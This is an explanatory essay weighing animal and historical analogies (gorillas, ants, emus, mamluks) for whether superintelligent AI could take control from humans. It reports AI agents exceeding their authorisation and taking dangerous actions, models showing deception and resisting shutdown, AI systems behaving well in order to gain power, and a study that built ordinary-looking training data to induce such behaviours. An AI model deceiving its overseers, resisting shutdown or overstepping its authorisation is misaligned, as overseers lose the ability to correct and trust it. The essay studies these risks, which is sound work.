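The lines that led to humans and gorillas separated about ten million years ago. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, asks how gorillas would feel about this if they could tell us. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks they would regret it, since their species now has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He gives the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.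 Put as an argument, it runs:

1. Humans largely decide what happens to gorillas and the other great apes.
2. They can do so mainly because they are more intelligent, since gorillas are much stronger.
3. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than humans.
4. So those machines could come to decide what happens to humans.

The conclusion is only that machines could gain this power. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this reasoning the "second species" argument. His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) defends four claims that would also have to be true for machines to gain this power and for the result to be bad: people will build superintelligent AI systems, these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with ours, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future. He thinks there is a significant chance of all this unless people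 make a concerted effort to prevent it.

The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* gives reasons for the two claims about goals. Many training environments reward a system for pursuing goals, and a goal learned on small tasks may sometimes grow in scope. Human desires are complex, and engineers' tools for shaping a system's goals are inadequate. The comparison with gorillas provides no evidence for either claim, because both are about how engineers train machines. It supports only the last of Ngo's four claims, that a more intelligent species can end up in control.

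*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Greater intelligence is therefore not enough by itself, and humans' control over other species must also depend on something else.

Culture is the obvious candidate to explain humans' power over other animals. Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Even well-equipped people can fail without local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably did not prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived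 because the Yandruwandha took him in.

People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they could not decide the future of gorillas. They gained that power by accumulating knowledge and tools and by growing in number. The second step of the argument should therefore be that humans control apes because humans are intelligent enough to build on what others have learned.

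This correction doesn't make the argument much more reassuring. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they would not start from nothing. If one copy of a system learned something new, engineers or the system itself could pass it to the other copies without years of schooling.

Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and use AI systems. He adds that this control may not be enough to get the results people want. In his report, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised this to more than 10%.

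### Why ants thrive and apes do not

A larger gap in intelligence does not seem to lead to worse treatment, since ants are doing no worse than apes. Patrick Schultheiss and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or about 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain more carbon than all wild birds and mammals combined. Most live in tropical forests and savannas, where few people ever try to control them. Clearing a forest can wipe out ant species that nobody has described, which the total does not show, but people do not endanger ants as a group.

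All seven species of great ape other than our own are endangered or critically endangered. Their estimated total population is between half a million and a million, so there are at least 8,000 people for each of them. They are doing badly even though people care about them far more than about ants. Laws protect them almost everywhere they live, charities raise money for them, and few governments still allow invasive experiments on them.

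Differences in how ants and apes live explain most of this. Orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees need large areas of forest, often on land that people want for palm oil, timber, mines or farms, while an ant colony can live under a paving stone. Apes are also large enough to be worth hunting for meat, and they can't hide as easily as ants.

Gorillas breed slowly, so their losses are hard to replace. A female usually has one baby every four to six years. If a quarter of a population of 1,000 gorillas are breeding females, and each gives birth every four and a half years, about 55 babies are born a year. Some of those die young, so hunters who killed 50 gorillas a year would push the population into decline. In some ant species, by contrast, a mature colony releases thousands of young queens in a year. Nearly all of them die, but only a few need to found new colonies to maintain the population.

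Rhesus macaques are far closer to gorillas than to ants in intelligence, but they eat almost anything and many females give birth every year. They live in large numbers in Indian cities, where they steal food and annoy residents. This suggests that apes are in trouble because of what they need and how slowly they breed, and that being slightly closer to us in intelligence gives them little protection.

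People did not make every kind of ape rare. The Verge Today's *Mountain gorilla genome sequencing study* reports that geneticists' results suggested there had been only hundreds of mountain gorillas for many thousands of years. The geneticists had expected to find that humans had greatly reduced the number in recent centuries.

Mountain gorillas also show that people can reverse a decline with enough effort. Their population in the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, grew from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016. Guards removed snares, vets treated sick and injured gorillas, and tourists paid for much of the work. Rwanda now charges foreign visitors $1,500 to spend an hour with a gorilla family. Far fewer people do this kind of work for Grauer's gorillas, which live further west in the Congo and whose numbers fell steeply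 during and after the wars of the 1990s.

Humans are much more like gorillas than like ants in body size, breeding rate and need for land. We also need clean water, farmland and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Our main advantages over gorillas are that there are eight billion of us and that we live on every continent. An AI system that needed little land or energy might leave most people alone without caring about them, as we do with most ants.

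However, ants may be safe partly because human power is limited. People leave most forest soil undisturbed because it contains nothing they can profitably use. The indifferent superintelligence that Soares describes would have a use for every living thing, so it would kill both ants and apes.

### Cats, emus and mosquitoes

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, doubts that greater intelligence brings control. In a 2016 talk, *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend the rest of his career studying feline psychology and still couldn't make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski defended using a disabled man as his example on the grounds that an AI system would also start without a body and would have to persuade people to do what it wanted. A large enough gap in intelligence might even make persuasion harder, since the AI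 might be no more able to think like a human than people are to think like a cat.

His next example was Einstein, whom he described as burly. Einstein could grab the cat, but his intelligence would not help him much, and the cat might do quite well in the struggle. Cegłowski then described how soldiers with machine guns in 1930s Australia tried to kill the emus that were damaging crops. The birds scattered, and the army gave up.

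Maciej Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have made an unwilling cat get into a carrier. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that Hawking could have hired someone to catch the cat. A system with an internet connection could likewise trade shares, rent computers, and phone and hire people. It would also find people easier to influence than cats, because people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, and so can be persuaded, bribed or blackmailed.

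The reply is that the weaker side can win a single encounter, but repeated encounters favour the side that learns faster. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The history of the emus after 1932 supports this. The soldiers claimed fewer than a thousand kills with nearly ten thousand rounds of ammunition. Two years later the authorities were paying bounties instead, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 in six months. Farmers also put up fences. Settlers and sealers had wiped out the local emus on King Island and Kangaroo Island more than a century earlier, because the birds could not escape.

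Cegłowski's examples are a stronger argument against the idea that a superintelligence would get its way immediately and in everything. A cat can stop its owner from putting it in a carrier, but the owner still decides where it lives and whether it has kittens. People could similarly thwart an AI system many times and still lose control of what matters most to them.

MIRI's example of mosquitoes is less favourable to its case. MIRI describes a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons. The sons inherit the modification and also father only sons, until too few females remain for the population to survive. Researchers have since eliminated caged populations with related methods, but nobody had released a self-spreading version in the wild by the end of 2025. Malaria, which mosquitoes carry, still kills about 600,000 people a year after more than a century of efforts to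 stop it.

Mosquitoes have survived our efforts to kill them partly because they breed so fast. A mosquito generation can take only a few weeks, compared with about twenty-five years for humans, so a mosquito population can evolve resistance to a new insecticide within a few years.

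## The objection that people build AI

People design AI systems, choose what they learn from, own the computers they run on and work beside them every day. Mosquitoes, emus and gorillas had no part in shaping people, and neither did the Aztecs in shaping Cortés. Carlsmith raised this difference as an objection to the comparison with chimpanzees, and others think it is large enough that comparisons with animals and conquered peoples do more harm than good.

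### Barnett's case against analogies

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, collected ten comparisons that people had used to explain the dangers of AI:

- a superior alien species that comes to be our slaves for ever (Stuart Russell);
- an octopus that doesn't exist yet, so that people must guess how it will behave by studying sea snails (the podcast host Rob Wiblin);
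- an unseen actress who is playing a character for now (Eliezer Yudkowsky);
- humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who mostly want other things (Nate Soares);
- the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts something he can't stop (the mathematician Norbert Wiener);
- nuclear weapons, because everybody loses if they are used (Geoffrey Hinton);
- an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it is out (Joe Carlsmith);
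- a corporation, whose aims can differ from any simple average of its members' aims (Ajeya Cotra);
- a spirit that programmers summon without knowing what will arrive (the journalist Ezra Klein);
- the Terminator (a blogger who writes as skluug).

The blogger replied that the last one isn't really an analogy, because the film literally portrays an AI system turning on people.

Barnett accepts that an analogy can explain a new idea or convey how somebody sees a problem, but he objects when people treat it as evidence. He thinks this leaves listeners with a detailed picture of how future AI systems will behave, as if it came from a worked-out model, when nobody has stated one.

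Barnett also thinks people choose comparisons for the feeling they evoke. Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, once compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee comparison shows an AI system's good behaviour could be deceptive, but says it gives no reason to think such behaviour probably is.

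Barnett makes the same complaint about Soares's comparison with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet modern people use contraception, so an AI system might stop pursuing what its training rewarded once its circumstances changed. Barnett asks why people don't compare training with what a person learns in one lifetime. He cites Quintin Pope, another critic of arguments for AI risk, who objects that the analogy treats humanity as one system that learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one, when no individual made that move. Each brain learns afresh from birth, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two systems with different training, and it is unsurprising that they behave differently. The objection is good but incomplete, because both of them inherit genes that evolution shaped mostly in the older environment.

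Barnett thinks a comparison can support a prediction only as one case in a class, and only after someone has looked for all the relevant cases, not just the vivid ones. Miller's catalogue of takeovers would not support a prediction by this standard.

Barnett then describes the future he expects, which he presents as a picture and not an argument. He expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society", shaped by engineers to do work that people do now. Because they learn from human writing, he expects them to share many of our concepts and speak our languages, and to befriend hundreds of millions of people. He thinks developers and customers will inspect them and keep the ones they trust, progress will probably be gradual, and governments will regulate AI much more as its effects grow. He adds that plenty could still go wrong.

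Barnett describes a period when AI systems match people and begin to slightly exceed them. The comparisons with dogs and ants concern a later period, when the gap is much larger. Someone could accept everything Barnett expects and still ask how people would inspect systems whose work they could no longer follow.

### Replies to Barnett

When an analogy makes one specific point, most of the differences between the two cases don't matter. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the example of cigarettes. Governments regulate cigarettes because they do more harm than good, so if AI might do more harm than good, governments should regulate it too. A critic could refute this by showing that AI lacks the harm, or that harm isn't what justifies regulating cigarettes, but not by pointing out that people don't smoke AI. By the same standard, Wiblin's octopus is a fair way to say that today's systems may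 reveal little about later ones, but it would be a bad way to argue that later ones will be hostile.

In the comments on Barnett's post, Chris Leong defended the chimpanzee analogy as a reminder that upbringing isn't everything. He argued that many people suppose treating an AI system well will make it good, as they hope it will with a child. He suggested that writers offer analogies in pairs and say where between the two they expect AI to fall. Another reader thought the golden retriever was the less representative example, since people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, whereas researchers don't selectively breed chimpanzees. The dog is the better comparison here, although selection can also have bad results, as it has in bulldogs.

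David Manheim's objection is harder to answer. Barnett had called his own view a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim replied that Barnett had given no explicit model for that either, so it was reasoning by analogy "with extra steps". Anyone who extrapolates from today's chatbots to a more capable system is using the chatbots as an analogy for that system, and has to defend that choice as they would any other analogy.

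Another reader noticed that Barnett's wording brings human children to mind. The same passage would have sounded alarming if it had begun by describing machines with unknown aims, then said they would be everywhere and make friends with everyone. Barnett answered that he had been evocative on purpose and had said so.

Today's AI systems have one great advantage over dogs and gorillas as a source of analogies, because researchers can run experiments on them. But they are so familiar that people may assume whatever has been true of them so far will stay true.

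### AI as a normal technology

Barnett wanted detailed arguments about AI itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one the following year in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

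Much of their argument depends on separating intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They don't think mice, chimpanzees, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They think power is what matters, and that people have gained it from technology. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate, and in that sense they are already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology.

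The comparison between a modern and a medieval society starts from the same fact, but in that comparison AI is on the opposing side. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a different conclusion because they count AI among the tools that add to human power.

They think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, not with unaided people, and they see no useful sense in which the AI system is more intelligent than people with that help. They concede that chess is an exception, since a person playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than to accept its moves, but they think few tasks outside games are like this. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest.

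"AI as Normal Technology" argues that in some fields chance limits what anyone can achieve, and that people are already close to the limit. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system that was very good at raising money for charity would not clearly refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly.

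Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable. As they describe it, people fear that capability will give AI systems power and that humans will lose control as a result. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to make its aims safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power from it, using methods from other kinds of engineering. An operator can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a limit. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because either the person would start approving without looking or a competitor that skipped the checks would win.

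Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch dangerous systems early. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Ordinary caution would not catch a system that behaved well in order to gain power and misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

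### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Scott Alexander, a blogger who works with Kokotajlo, disputes six of their claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Three of them matter most for the animal comparisons:

- superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible;
- people can make AI safe enough by controlling it, without aligning it;
- policymakers can give less priority to risks that are still speculative.

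Suppose AI systems became as dominant in research, negotiation and military planning as they are in chess. "People with AI" would then mean people who accept the AI's decisions. They would still formally be in charge, but their own judgement would add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore reassuring only if AI becomes this dominant in few important fields, and distinguishing intelligence from power doesn't tell us how many there will be.

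Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that businesses will keep AI under control comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and dropped out. They also discuss social media, where companies arguably neglected safety and the market did not correct them, because a car crash is obvious but it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. An AI system that gave a million managers slightly self-serving advice would be more like social media. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where the temptation to hand over power may be greatest.

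*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that AI this advanced would be the first human-like form of life that people had dealt with since the Neanderthals died out. At the very least, there would be a major public debate about whether such systems were conscious and should have legal rights. This objection brings back the idea of AI as a separate species, which Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to leave out, but much of its force depends on whether such systems would be conscious, and nobody can answer that yet. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that their essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is the reason, it doesn't show that they are wrong.

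In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thought the word "normal" had misled some readers, and that ideally the title would have been "AI as Technology". They had not meant that adapting to AI would be easy. Institutions would have to react nimbly to effects nobody could foresee, and should not take false comfort from predictions. This is sensible advice, but if nobody can foresee the effects, it is harder to be confident that people will stay in control.

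The institute has since published a related essay, *AI as Social Technology*, in which Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that people who write about the arrival of general AI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone.

### Nielsen's scale

Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen looks further ahead in *How Big Is AI?* (2026). He ranks four kinds of comparison by how far the new thing exceeds unaided humans, and recommends a different one for each time horizon.

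| Comparison | Size of the gap | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, mobile phones, the internet | Small: people use a tool | Product plans for 2026 |
| The invention of tools, farming and industry | Medium: society changes but people still run it | Company strategy and public policy for the next several decades |
| Animals and humans | Large: a different level of thinking | Speculation about the next hundred years |
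| Gods and humans | Almost unlimited | Testing the most extreme possibilities |

He expects the animal in the third row to change over time. In about 30 years humans may be like chimpanzees beside AI, and in a hundred years like dogs, hamsters, ants or even amoebae. He rejects the comparison with an all-powerful god because AI will always need computers and energy. The Norse gods seem to him a closer match because they could be tricked and killed, but he prefers Thor's hammer, which is immensely powerful and does nothing until somebody picks it up.

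On this scale, whether AI is more like the internet or another species depends on how large the gap between AI and humans becomes, and when. Nielsen would switch from analogies with economic revolutions to analogies with animals once that gap exceeds the widest gap between two humans, such as the one between the mathematician John von Neumann and an average person. He bets that this will not happen for another 30 years.

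Nielsen's dates are hard to reconcile. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence arrives around 2030. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be far ahead of even von Neumann, so if Nielsen means the same thing, then by his own rule the animal analogies apply from 2030, 25 years earlier than he says.

The scale also leaves out who is in charge. Nielsen thinks people could be as far below AI in intellect as dogs are below people and still control it, because "Humans will still own AI, since we created it." But he gives no argument that ownership would survive such a large gap, and later in the essay he wonders whether AI will keep people as cherished pets, in which case people would not own it.

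### Whether making AI gives people control of it

Developers' choices shape how an AI system behaves, but not always in the way they intended. After a language model has learned from a huge body of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which this later training changed behaviour unrelated to the examples. Training on insecure computer code made models misbehave in many other situations. Training on outdated bird names led a model to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Data on business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

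People had found only a few dozen such cases, so Ye and colleagues automated the search. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and acting distressed, and used several search methods to produce 6,575 sets of about 150 training examples each. Each set looked ordinary, but training a small model on it made the model show one of the behaviours more often. One set consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When the team trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the sets had the intended effect on all five.

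The team also asked machine learning researchers to read some of the sets and choose the effect from a list of the eight behaviours. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many sets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. On the stricter test of naming the behaviour the search had targeted, they scored 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 57% for a leading AI system.

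Ye and colleagues deliberately looked for surprising training data, so their collection shows that a great deal of it can exist, but not how often ordinary training data surprises developers. The models were small, the effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the team repeated the training.

Even so, the experiment weakens Barnett's expectation that engineering will directly determine how AI systems behave. Engineering may well determine their behaviour without the engineers knowing in advance what it will be. Barnett can fairly reply that developers can correct what they find. Anthropic used what it learned about the business data to improve the training of its next model, Opus 4.8, and no breeder could change a bulldog that quickly. But this kind of correction is possible only if somebody notices the fault and the system doesn't prevent the repair.

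In 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their authorisation and taken dangerous actions that no human directed. The company could still investigate and strengthen its safeguards, so it had not lost control for good. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that tests exist to expose such failures before anyone relies on a system, but that answer works only if the system stays inside the test. OpenAI's remedies include both alignment and control, and slowing the growth of capabilities when safeguards need time to catch up.

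Owning and training people has not always kept the owner in charge. Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as soldiers. These soldiers, called mamluks, usually gained their freedom when their training ended, but they owed their careers to him. His training worked in that they stayed loyal to him until he died in 1249, but they were not loyal to his son Turanshah, who gave important posts to his own followers. They killed Turanshah in May 1250, and mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. The case doesn't show that AI systems will revolt, because al-Salih had far less influence over his soldiers' minds than a developer has over an AI system, and he could not retrain them all at once.

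## Whether the gap is one of degree or of kind

Turanshah lost his throne to soldiers whose minds worked much like his own, so he would have understood their plans if someone had told him. A dog whose owner takes a job in another city can't understand why the household is moving, however patiently anyone explains it.

If people could understand a superintelligence given enough time and help, as Turanshah could have understood his soldiers, the gap would be one of degree, and the medieval comparison would be a better guide than the animal ones. Otherwise, the gap would be one of kind.

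### Universal machines and universal explainers

The best argument that the gap is one of degree comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate every other if given the other machine's rules on its tape. Simpler machines can't do this. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on can't check that a row of opening brackets has as many closing ones, because a long enough row has more brackets than it can count. With an unlimited tape to write on, it could compute anything that any known kind of computer can. Further improvements would make it faster without adding to what it can compute. A cheap phone could therefore run any program that a supercomputer runs, given enough storage and time.

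In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that superintelligent AI was possible, though probably centuries away. He doubted that it would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. If people are already above the threshold of universality that Turing's machines crossed, a superior mind would differ from ours mainly in speed, and we could follow what it did by playing it back in "extreme slow motion".

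Aaronson later stated this as a conjecture: for every possible AI, there is some number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI if it ran *k* times slower. He allowed that *k* might be something like 10^20. At that speed, one second of the AI's thought would take about three trillion years to play back, more than two hundred times the age of the universe. The gap would be one of degree in theory, but no one could live long enough to follow even that one second.

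The physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He argues this in passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, we can add them with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If we lack something that no machine could supply, then only superhumans could explain part of the world, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

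The second half of the reply is weaker than the first. Chimpanzees can't learn quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch thinks humans differ from chimpanzees because the abilities involved in explaining arrived together, in one jump. He assumes this only tentatively, because he knows of no plausible argument for separate levels. One jump in the history of life doesn't show whether another is possible.

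### Computing without understanding

A large language model does on the order of 100 billion multiplications to produce one word. A person doing them by hand, at one every ten seconds and without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to produce the same word. She would have done exactly the same computation as the model without having any idea what the sentence was about.

Several people in the discussion of Deutsch's book distinguish computing an answer from understanding it. One says that using an endless notebook and endless time to compute a very fast-growing function would have little to do with understanding the answer. Another says he could have taught his kindergarten self every step of Boolean logic, but the child would not have known why he was doing it and could not have worked out a step again if he forgot it. A third replies that Deutsch's claim is about explaining, which Deutsch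 treats as more than computing. That is a fair reading, but it means that Turing's result cannot prove the claim, because a universal computer runs whatever program somebody gives it, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation.

The argument from computation may also prove too much. An immortal dog trained to push levers according to a long list of rules could in principle carry out a program that does calculus, but few people would say the dog understood calculus.

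Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raises a related objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog, The Technium. He points out that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, which no real thinker has. Understanding a one-second decision is of no use to a person in danger if it takes them a year, so "enough time" has to mean time that people will actually have.

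### Abilities that people might lack

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence draws on abilities that some people lack. People with congenital amusia may be clever and hear perfectly well, but they can't recognise a simple tune however long they think about it. Bostrom infers that human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as on general processing power. There may be other useful circuits that no human or animal has, and a mind with one might easily understand things that no human could.

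Deutsch argued in a podcast (Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*) that a specialised part of the brain can only be another computer, connected to the rest by electrical and chemical signals. In his view, an artificial device that sent the same signals could do the same job, so somebody born without the circuits for love could gain the ability to feel it.

Bostrom and Deutsch could both be right. People could then catch up with a superintelligence, but only with brain implants that nobody knows how to make. Deutsch also told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect. By that standard, the gap between humans and apes is also one of degree, even though living apes have no way to close it.

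Patel also pressed Deutsch on differences between people. In a national survey, between 21 and 24% of Americans had the lowest level of literacy, which Patel described as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, apart from those with brain damage, these people could learn even quantum computing if they wanted it enough and absorbed the culture around it. Patel answered that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that people's brains differ. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but he offered no evidence for it.

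He can defend a gap of degree without winning this argument. Even if only one person in a thousand could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, those eight million people could advise the rest. The others would have to trust them, as most people already trust engineers.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

A gap in speed alone could still be very large. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagined an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added many copies of it, along with sped-up versions of other great minds, and expected that people would have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what these minds produced.

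The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that speed is of limited use when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra part doubles the number of theories a scientist could consider, a scientist who works a thousand times faster could search theories with only about ten more parts in the same time, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Pinker thought progress depends far more on knowing where to look and on experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten. Aaronson answered that his imaginary AI already has Einstein's sense of where to look.

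Pinker regards talk of superintelligence as muddled, but his argument also supports the view that the gap is one of kind. If he is right that the quality of a search matters much more than its speed, a mind that looked in better places than we do could find theories that we would not reach by thinking faster. We might still be able to learn those theories afterwards, as students learn relativity even though they could not have discovered it.

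### How far apart people are

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* uses a drawing to argue for a very large gap. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. The two humans are almost touching because their brains have the same parts with minor differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either in design. Yudkowsky thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

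Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how far apart different minds are placed on a scale of intelligence. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates this with two invented scales and an AI that gains two points a year. On the first, the village idiot scores 60 and Einstein 200, so the AI takes 70 years to get from one to the other. On the second, which Alexander bases on evolution and brain structure, a chimpanzee scores 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, so the AI takes only five years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

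The FAQ then says that superintelligences will be as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot, and might therefore have an advantage over us like ours over lions. This doesn't follow on the second scale, where Einstein is only 10 points above the village idiot, who is 30 points above the chimpanzee. Anyone who thinks the differences between people are tiny can't use one of them to argue for a gap as large as the one between us and lions. At two points a year, the AI would need 15 years after passing Einstein to lead him by the 30 points that separate the village idiot from the chimpanzee.

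Alexander later had doubts about the second scale. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses the researcher Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. If people really were so close together, the programs should have passed them all quickly. Alexander considers several explanations:

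- Harmful mutations may make some people much worse at a task than others. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this says little about how hard the machine was to build or improve.
- People may use very little of their brains for chess. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks.
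- Programs may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that they average out within the human range for a long time.
- The human range may simply be enormous, with Einstein as far above an average person as that person is above a mouse.

Brain measurements do not settle whether the gap is one of degree or of kind, because the result depends on how the measurements are compared. One common measure, which compares brain size with body size, gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, while humans score only three times as high as chimpanzees. But if the scores are subtracted instead, the step from chimpanzees to humans is more than twice as large as the step from mice to chimpanzees.

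In mathematics, a more recent case, the best language models still failed many word problems written for schoolchildren in late 2021, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That progress was much faster than in chess, but much slower than Yudkowsky's drawing might suggest. How quickly machines pass people is evidence about how much warning we will have, but it is little evidence about whether we could understand what they do afterwards.

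### Whether there is one scale at all

Kelly thinks it is a mistake to place minds on a single scale of intelligence. He doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AI systems will think differently from us without being above us.

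Mixed abilities have no natural ranking. If one mind scores 9 for memory and 3 for planning, and another scores 3 and 9, which one ranks higher depends on how much weight each ability gets. But a mind that scores 9 on both ranks above a mind that scores 3 on both, whatever the weights. A superintelligence would be close to the second case, so it is meaningful to call it more intelligent than humans even if no single scale of intelligence exists.

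An AI system might not need to be ahead at everything, either, but only at the few abilities that bring control, such as planning, persuading and inventing. Squirrels have a better memory for acorns than people do, but people still decide which woods to cut down.

The Technium also asks why humans could not already be at or near the limit of intelligence, since every physical quantity that scientists know of has a limit. But that limit could be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is far above a sprinter's speed.

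The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that there is no single scale of intelligence. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. Neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result would then be good evidence of how capable a system is in general. The gap could also be one of kind in one subject, one of degree in another, and in humanity's favour in a third. No single analogy would cover all three cases, but the unevenness could help people who have to supervise such a system, provided they know which subjects are which.

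### Counting neurons

Neuron counts might seem a more objective way to compare brains. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) dissolved brain tissue in detergent and counted the cell nuclei under a microscope. They examined only one or two animals from each of eight carnivore species. The table compares their figures for dogs and bears with commonly cited estimates for other animals. The cerebral cortex is the outer part of a mammal's brain and carries out much of its perception, planning and memory.

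| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | About 250,000, varying by species | Ants have no cortex |
| Dog | 2.25 billion | 528 million |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 251 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

A human has about 38 times as many neurons as a dog, and a dog has about 9,000 times as many as an ant. On this measure, the gap between ant and dog is far larger than the one between dog and human, so people who use ants and dogs interchangeably in these analogies treat very different gaps as the same.

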